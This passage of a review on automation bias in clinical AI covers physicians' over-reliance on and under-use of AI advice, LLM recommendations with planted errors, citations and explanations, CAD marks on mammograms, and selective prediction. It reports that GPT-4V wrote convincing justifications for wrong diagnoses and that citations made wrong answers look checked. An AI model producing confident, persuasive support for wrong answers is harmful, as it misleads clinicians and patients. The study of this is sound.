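The second experiment is harder to excuse, because the physicians rated a useless drug about 68 for patients with one label and 47 for patients with the other. They may have been reporting that about 70% of treated patients recovered, forgetting that untreated patients recovered just as often. People make that mistake without any AI, but the mistake does not explain why the physicians' ratings differed by about 20 points between the two labels.

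Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself. After all 60 patients, they rated its reliability an average of 3.65 out of 5. These ratings did not predict how closely a physician's treatment followed the AI's labels.

No group in the experiments received labels from a human expert, and none worked without labels, so the experiments do not show that the physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. The physicians also had no other information, whereas in a hospital they would know the patient's history and something about the disease.

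### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also err by rejecting advice that would have helped. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to good predictions.

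Under-use can cause more errors than automation bias does. The clinician in the earlier worked example, with a RAIR and an RSR of 60% each, reached a final accuracy of 87.6%. If she became much more sceptical, she might resist 90% of the wrong advice but adopt only 10% of the correct advice. In 1,000 cases, she would then spoil 8 answers instead of 32, but correct only 18 mistakes instead of 108. Her accuracy would fall to 81%, and 66 more patients would get a wrong answer. A hospital would probably not notice, because each of those errors would look like an ordinary misjudgement rather than a failure to use the software.

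Whether over-reliance or under-use is more common depends on the people and the task. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject advice on 21 short cases. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The 16.5% may be too high, because the team counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

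The recommendations were wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, so a participant who rejected all of them would have made the right decision 52% of the time. The participants were right 66% of the time, which means they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the team did not ask them for their own diagnosis first, and most were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses alone.

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* pooled 12 studies with 67,700 evaluations and found that all groups of clinicians improved with AI, but dermatologists improved the least and non-dermatologists the most. Low reliance on AI could explain dermatologists' smaller gain, but they also make fewer mistakes for it to correct, so the smaller gain alone isn't evidence that they ignore good advice.

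### Does experience protect?

In most of these experiments, less experienced people followed wrong advice more often. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides one of the clearer comparisons, because nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some harmless variations in the shape of blood vessels resemble one. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14 with AI, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only nine readers, one unusually careful or careless person could change these results substantially.

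The preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result from even less data. The software it tested underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. When the software was wrong, the trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and the fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%).

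When the software was right, the trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and the trained clinicians in 9 of 16. This difference of two decisions is no evidence for Leroy and colleagues' suggestion that the trained clinicians may have been too sceptical of good advice.

One of the two cases with wrong advice was also flawed. The researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Four of the six participants who saw this suggestion reached the wrong decision, but so did three of the six who worked without the software, so the result is weak evidence of automation bias.

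In an older study, the most skilled mammogram readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes how Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without the software. Among the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, the software was associated with a rise in sensitivity of 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers. Among the six best readers, sensitivity fell by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers, or about two more missed cancers per reader. Because the team used the same data to separate better from worse readers and easy from difficult cancers, the size of that fall needs confirmation in a new sample.

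These results are compatible. An expert can resist a larger share of wrong advice than a beginner and still lose more accuracy from it, because she would have got more of those cases right alone. Wrong advice on a difficult cancer lowers a weaker reader's accuracy only a little, since she would probably have missed the cancer anyway.

Experience probably helps only when it gives the clinician independent evidence about the case. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless vessel variations can recognise one when the software falsely marks it. The physicians who treated the invented disease had over ten years of practice on average, but they could not use that experience to judge who would respond to the drug.

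### Difficulty and ease of checking

One case in Gaube's experiment was easy enough that most doctors got it right even with wrong advice. Another was so difficult that they often got it wrong even with good advice, perhaps because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule. The quality of the advice made a large difference in two cases where the abnormality was somewhere doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Good advice would have directed them there, but doctors given bad advice had to think of looking there themselves.

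The difficulty of a case doesn't determine how easily a clinician can check the advice. A small collapse at the top of a lung is easy to miss, but once someone has pointed it out, a magnified view may show whether it is there. A BI-RADS category can be hard to check even when the radiologist has seen everything on the film, because she has to judge how suspicious the findings look. A false mark is also easier to check than a missing one, because she can examine the marked spot instead of searching the whole film.

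Making advice easy to check helps only if people check it. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had an accurate gauge in front of them. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants gave the advice lower trust ratings on cases they found more difficult, so people don't necessarily trust the AI more when a case is hard.

The evidence on both factors is weak because the researchers mostly noticed these differences afterwards, in a handful of cases. A proper test would give people the same wrong advice on the same films and vary only how quickly they could check it.

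### Earlier correct advice and artificial error rates

Dratsch and colleagues first gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions, which may have led them to trust the system before it started making mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict this, but no group in the experiment started with wrong suggestions, so the effect of starting with correct ones is unknown.

Seeing a system make errors lowers trust in it, though sometimes only slightly. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right, and awarded or deducted points. Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases, but only in one of the two sets of cases. In the radiography experiment, trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after at most three examinations. Neither result shows that people became better at rejecting wrong advice, and in Gaube's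 experiment radiologists followed wrong advice despite low ratings.

The experiments also differ in who or what produced the advice and how often it was wrong.

| Study | Source of the advice | Wrong or biased advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 50 films | None reported |
| Gaube and colleagues | Human experts, sometimes labelled as AI | 2 of 8 cases | No |
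| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard and deliberately biased predictions | 3 of 6 cases | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | Working model | 9 of 21 examinations | Yes |
| Leroy and colleagues | Working model on selected cases | 2 of 8 cases | Yes |
| Vinas and colleagues | Simulated AI | All labels uninformative | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | LLM-written, with deliberate errors | 11 of 21 cases | No |

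In every row, at least about a quarter of the advice was wrong or biased. Invented errors may also be more or less convincing than those of a real model. A researcher might suggest a neighbouring BI-RADS category that many radiologists would accept, or a category that almost anybody would reject. Results from simulated advice can show that people follow wrong suggestions, but they are weak evidence of how often a particular product would mislead its users.

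In the mammography experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 films. Inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62% of cases and very experienced radiologists in about 71%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded to right and wrong advice exactly as before, they would have been right in about 77% and 80% of cases, respectively.

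## Advice from language models, with explanations and citations

A doctor who sees a sepsis score of 70% knows that her patient may be in danger, but she still has to find the infection and choose a treatment. In one reply, an LLM can name pneumonia as the likely source, point to the cough and low oxygen level, recommend an antibiotic and cite a guideline. She could copy the reply into her notes without forming her own view, which is hard to do with a score.

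Reasons and sources should make advice easier to check. If the reply mentions a low oxygen level that isn't in the record, the doctor can catch an error that a score alone would have hidden. But an LLM can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one, and support it with plausible reasons.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested how such errors affect physicians who know about them. They ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and later published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically.

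Participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. One group received error-free recommendations, but the researchers had planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three cases. Physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps.

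The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group averaged 84.9%; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The average covers all six cases, although only three had errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. If participants who never consulted ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss averaged about 40 points among those who did.

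Twenty hours of training did not eliminate automation bias among the physicians. It is unknown whether the training reduced this bias, because everyone in the trial had taken the course.

### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this resembles the effect of any wrong information. A physician would presumably also do worse with a misprinted textbook or a colleague's mistaken opinion. To show that the machine made a difference, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from a human source. In Gaube's experiment, varying the stated source made no detectable difference to radiologists' diagnoses.

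Another limitation is that the control group received error-free advice instead of no advice. As in the mammography experiment, the difference between the groups combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

The source of an error, such as a wrong antibiotic, matters to a hospital choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to the patient. If physicians find plausible wrong information hard to resist from anyone, a course on the weaknesses of LLMs will leave most of the problem unaddressed.

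Zwaan and colleagues suggest judging reliance by relative accuracy, meaning how accurate the model is compared with the clinician, and by complementary errors, meaning whether the two go wrong on different cases. The two factors combine in four ways:

| | Errors mostly on the same cases | Errors mostly on different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model more accurate | Following it is nearly always right | Follow it in general, but override it where the clinician is strong |
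| Clinician more accurate | The advice adds little | Use it as a second opinion on cases the clinician finds hard |

Under this scheme, the same behaviour can be sensible with one system and harmful with another. Physicians in Qazi's trial who followed every recommendation would have done very well in the control group and badly in the other group, where half the recommendations contained errors. They were not told which group they were in, and most would have expected a far lower error rate from ChatGPT.

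### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues studied wrong advice the model had produced by itself. Their system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches a collection of dermatology texts and gives the ten most relevant passages to an LLM, which answers and lists the ones it used. The version physicians saw ran on Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can install on their own computers.

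Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

The published counts are detailed enough to fill in the table from the earlier worked example with real decisions:

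| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

When they reconsidered their answers with CORA, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In six of the 23, CORA had also given the right answer, so these changes were probably slips or second thoughts. Second thoughts may also explain some of the corrections, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. They probably explain few, because the physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers where CORA was also wrong, although those may have been the hardest questions.

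Physicians responded very differently depending on whether they thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer. Suppose an LLM recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that recommends doxycycline for rosacea. The cited passage is real and covers the right disease and drug, but it does not address pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because the answer appears to have been checked.

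The evidence for that is still thin. The finding on resistance to wrong advice is based on 48 decisions, and the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the citations. They recorded how physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who had begun to doubt her own answer may have been more likely both to find a cited passage convincing and to change her answer. Testing the effect of citations would require an experiment that randomly attached good citations, merely relevant ones or none to the same answers.

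The physicians were right to pay attention to the citations. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. The physicians erred partly by distrusting CORA too much when they found no support. In 75 of the decisions without support, only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first. CORA was right in 50 of these, and physicians rejected its correct answer in 33 of the 50. That is more than the 15 right answers they gave up because a wrong one seemed well supported.

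Citations could be more or less persuasive in clinical work than they were in the test of CORA. CORA's designers highlighted the relevant sentences and withheld the names of the sources, and the physicians had to rate every passage before continuing. A busy doctor may see the name of a respected guideline and never open it. The test also included only questions for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient, which was under half of the original set.

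### Written explanations for patients and physicians

Explanations can be persuasive even without citations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of showing participants an AI's reading of a skin photograph: the prediction and its confidence alone, or together with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The paper is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

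Image-recognition models made the predictions. GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images, then wrote a justification for each one, right or wrong, so its explanations played no part in producing the diagnosis. When an image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour in terms of the usual warning signs.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on exactly ten. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the change depended on whether the AI was right:

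| Presentation | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With GPT-4V explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

In every row, the loss is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The written explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. It still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanation would be worse than the bare prediction at accuracies below about 58%.

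In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each photograph. With AI, the share whose first choice was correct rose by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong predictions had little effect on their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, who thinks experts evaluate an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

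That is plausible, but without AI these physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The AI was wrong in about 380 of their decisions, and at that rate they would have got about 44 of those right on their own. An effect on 44 answers, divided among four kinds of explanation, would be hard to detect. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

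Xu and colleagues also report that people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with. This is partly a result of their definition, which counted participants as deferential if they gave no correct answers on the images that the AI got wrong. A weak diagnostician who ignored the AI altogether could easily meet that definition.

Half of the participants saw the AI's output before giving any answer. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the output first. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people. Their final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders. A later section covers trials that tested the order of human and AI judgement as a countermeasure.

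### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

Radiologists in another experiment appeared to benefit from fuller reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 short cases with scans. Some worked without an LLM, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

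Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no LLM. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Seeing a list of five diagnoses seems to have made errors harder for radiologists to reject. When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a single diagnosis. The list may look complete and so stop radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

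Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the top item on the list.

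More accurate advice may explain much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. In an analysis of only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. However, that analysis left out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference, and a separate statistical adjustment still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

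### Physicians with the model and the model alone

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had found a much larger gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

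The physicians may never have seen the excellent advice they appear to have ignored. The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined and applied to the full text of each case, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test whether poor prompting, attachment to a first impression or rejection of correct suggestions explained the result. Every available transcript showed that the physician had used the model, so non-use can't explain it.

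The gap almost disappeared in a second trial by the same research group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In this trial, 92 physicians made decisions about patient care that often have no single right answer, such as which treatment to start. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher after adjustment than those without it. They also took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

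*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists both trials alongside one by McDuff and colleagues, in which 20 physicians worked on difficult published cases and a diagnosis counted if it was among their ten suggestions. With CORA added, the results are:

| Study | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
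| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scores measure different things, so they cannot be compared between rows. In each row, though, physicians did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone.

The two trials by Goh and colleagues in the table compared finished work, so they do not show which decisions the physicians changed. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, examined revisions directly. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman, and answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4, and their decisions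 became more accurate when judged against clinical guidelines. The physicians were evidently willing to change their minds after reading a chatbot's advice, but, as with CORA, no group reconsidered without advice, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to GPT-4.

### When a physician should defer

MIRA, a system that works through a whole case by itself, has also scored higher than physicians. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on past emergency cases in a simulated health record (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). It questioned a simulated patient by text, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and proposed treatment. It was right in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. It ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes as already outdated.

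In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), four physicians provided the comparison, each working on a separate share of the cases. The 78.1% therefore depends on how good those four were at an unfamiliar task. They also had to question simulated patients instead of examining real ones. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), describes such systems as research developments that hospitals are not yet using.

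Suppose all the same that these accuracies held in a hospital, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, MIRA would be right and the physician wrong in about 192, and the reverse would be true in about 95. When exactly one of them is right, it is MIRA about two times out of three. In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy and *h* is the physician's, the odds in the model's favour are:

odds = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)]

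For MIRA, that ratio is 7.2 to 3.6, or about 2 to 1. A physician who disagrees with the model and has no special knowledge of the case should defer to it. She should overrule it if she has evidence that is more than twice as likely to appear when she is right as when the model is right. For example, if an algorithm that uses only a patient's record classifies him as fit to go home, a doctor who has watched him fail to climb a step has such evidence.

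Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to CORA. CORA and the physicians were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. This left fewer cases in which a physician could have corrected CORA, and when only one of them was right, it was CORA 78% of the time.

A JAMA essay described in Medical Economics argues that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding physicians to correct its errors will probably make care worse. The results in the table above fit that prediction, but physicians in those trials read the same text as the model and had little information that it lacked. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a hospital doctor, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.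 If that is right, some teams beat both, so a physician's review does not always make the result worse.

### Rarer errors

As models improve, physicians will probably catch a smaller share of their errors, even if they pay full attention. For a physician who is right 78.1% of the time and a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives odds of about 28 to 1 in the model's favour. She would need far stronger evidence to overrule this model than to overrule MIRA, so she would reasonably accept some wrong answers she would have questioned from a weaker system.

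AHRQ warns that rare errors encourage complacency, so a clinician is also unlikely to pay full attention when the advice is seldom wrong. This should apply to written advice, but none of the experiments above varied the error rate to test it. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, GPT-4 was wrong in at least a fifth of the radiology cases, and the altered ChatGPT advice was wrong in half.

A model whose errors are harder to catch can still do less harm overall if it makes fewer of them. In 1,000 cases, a model with MIRA's accuracy makes 122 errors, and a physician who catches half of them leaves 61. A model that is right 99% of the time makes ten, so even if she catches none, fewer patients receive a wrong diagnosis. The less accurate model could still be safer if those ten errors were much more dangerous than the 61, such as missed heart attacks rather than misnamed rashes.

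Besides following or overruling the model, a physician who disagrees with it can seek a second human opinion, an option Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma list, and she can often order a test. If the model attributes chest pain to a strained muscle and she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a clot in the lung, the model is probably right, but she should still investigate because missing a clot could kill the patient.

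## How the tool redirects attention

A program can change a clinician's judgement even when everything it shows is correct. Suppose a program that detects lung nodules correctly marks one in a patient's left lung. The patient also has a small collapse at the top of the right lung, which the program cannot detect. The radiologist looks at the mark first, measures the nodule and compares it with an old film. She then checks the rest of the new film faster than usual, because she has already found something and nothing else is marked, and she misses the collapse.

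She could also notice a faint line at the top of the right lung but dismiss it as a fold of skin, partly because the program did not mark it. Software can contribute to both failed search and wrong interpretation, which Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, gives as the two reasons radiologists miss cancers that are visible on a mammogram.

### Cancers without a mark

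Early evidence comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A British trial had found that CAD did not significantly change readers' overall sensitivity or specificity. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) then looked specifically at cancers the software had missed.

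Researchers selected mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Twenty readers from an earlier trial saw the films with marks added by software and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Nineteen other readers later judged the same films without the marks.

| Films | Right decisions with software | Right decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
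| 11 cancers, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The difference was largest for unmarked cancers. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers when they had the software and 54% when they did not.

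The software may not have caused all of that difference. In every row of the table, readers with the software recalled fewer women, even those whose cancers it had marked correctly. The researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. The first group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap for correctly marked cancers was only 9 points and could be due to chance, so general reluctance probably explains less than half of the 25-point gap for unmarked ones.

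Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly, while others found the abnormality but took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

Treating a missing mark as reassuring can be reasonable, because a missing mark can be more informative than a mark when a program marks most healthy films. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a program marks 9 of their 10 films and 70% of the others. Of the 702 marked films, 9 (1.3%) show cancer, hardly more than the 1% among all the women. Of the 298 unmarked films, only one (0.3%) does.

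The readers had also learned to rely on the absence of a mark. In the earlier trial, the software had left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases. In the new set it left nine unmarked, and the researchers did not tell the readers that it would miss more. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual proportion.

In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, readers took the software's false alarm rate into account when it reported cancer, but not when it reported none. This mistake is fairly minor because the false alarm rate changes the chance of cancer much less for unmarked films. If the program in the example marked only 10% of healthy films, the chance of cancer would rise from 1.3% to 8.3% for a marked film, but fall only from 0.3% to 0.1% for an unmarked one. For unmarked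 films, the number of cancers the software misses matters more, but readers seldom learn it.

Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the marked area. *The message matters* reports four experiments in which the software gave a verdict beside the mammogram instead of marking a spot. In two, a message appeared only when the software reported a cancer, and participants missed more cancers when there was no message. In the other two, every mammogram had a message, and participants missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall". They relied on the software more when every mammogram had a message, so an explicit all-clear may be more misleading than no message.

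Participants in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the marks. Alberdi's readers were also told to look at the films before the marks, but this did not prevent the difference in their results.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking records where a reader looks and for how long. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 mammography study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, used it to compare reading with and without a current AI system. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they looked longer at the areas with lesions and covered less of the breast, but were more accurate. Covering less of the breast is evidently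 not always harmful, at least when the AI usually directs the reader to the right place.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite effect on coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI marks, then read them again without marks at least two weeks later. When a mark correctly showed a lesion, they first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with marks always came first, however, so the radiologists may have looked more carefully because the task was new. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks on CT scans of the colon also drew readers to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

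The eye-tracking analysis covered only lesions with a correct mark, but the study also reported the radiologists' accuracy on 12 films where the lesion was unmarked and there were no false marks. With the marks switched on, one radiologist found 8 of these 12 lesions instead of 7, and another found 7 instead of 5. The third found only 2, compared with 8 without the marks. On the correctly marked films, this third radiologist took a median of about 5 seconds with the marks, against 13 and 15 for the others, and covered about half of the lung area. The combined total for the unmarked lesions fell only from 20 of 36 to 17 with the marks switched on, because the other two radiologists' gains partly offset the third's large drop.

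The mammography study in which sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer also used eye tracking. AuntMinnie reports that ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, which missed 14 of the cancers. On those 14, readers made 0.47 fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. The fixations lasted 0.56 seconds without AI and 0.54 seconds with it.

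These changes are small for such a large loss of sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the cancers and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them, but averages over a whole film can't show whether they looked. A reader could move her eyes at the usual pace and never look at the cancer.

With AI, readers were also less likely to recall healthy women whose films had false marks, and their specificity on these films rose from 21% to 39%. On one healthy woman's film, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A low-scoring mark may therefore reassure readers too. However, the unaided session always came first, so some of these changes could be due to readers seeing the same films again.

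### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

To avoid misleading clinicians, an AI could withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong and notify the user when it does, a design called selective prediction. According to a Radiological Society of North America press release, Gommers's team is developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists would get its support only when it is likely to help.

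Developers usually test this design by simulation. They collect decisions from clinicians and the AI separately, then calculate how accurate the two would be together, using the clinician's unaided answer wherever the AI would withhold its own. This assumes that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld a prediction decides as she would without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. As in their earlier study of biased predictions, the patients had acute respiratory failure. Such patients can have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which are treated with antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and steroids respectively. The AI therefore gave each patient three scores.

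Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the scores, and the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score. They also hid a few correct ones, because a real system would not choose perfectly. They chose 28 of the 135 scores to hide, and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong.

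The table gives the results for those 28 patient-and-condition pairs. The false-positive rate is the share of absent conditions that clinicians treated or diagnosed, and the false-negative rate is the share of conditions present that they neither treated nor diagnosed.

| | Without AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
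| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the scores eliminated nearly all the unnecessary treatment that the wrong scores had caused, but it did not reduce the number of conditions wrongly left untreated. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 31 untreated without AI, 41 when they saw the wrong scores and 42 when they saw a message in place of the scores. A simulation would have predicted 31 with the scores hidden.

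The rise from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but both estimates are imprecise (95% confidence intervals 22% to 42% and 31% to 53%). The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. Still, the diagnostic results point in the same direction. Clinicians made fewer false-positive and more false-negative diagnoses than they had without AI, so they seem to have become more inclined to answer "no".

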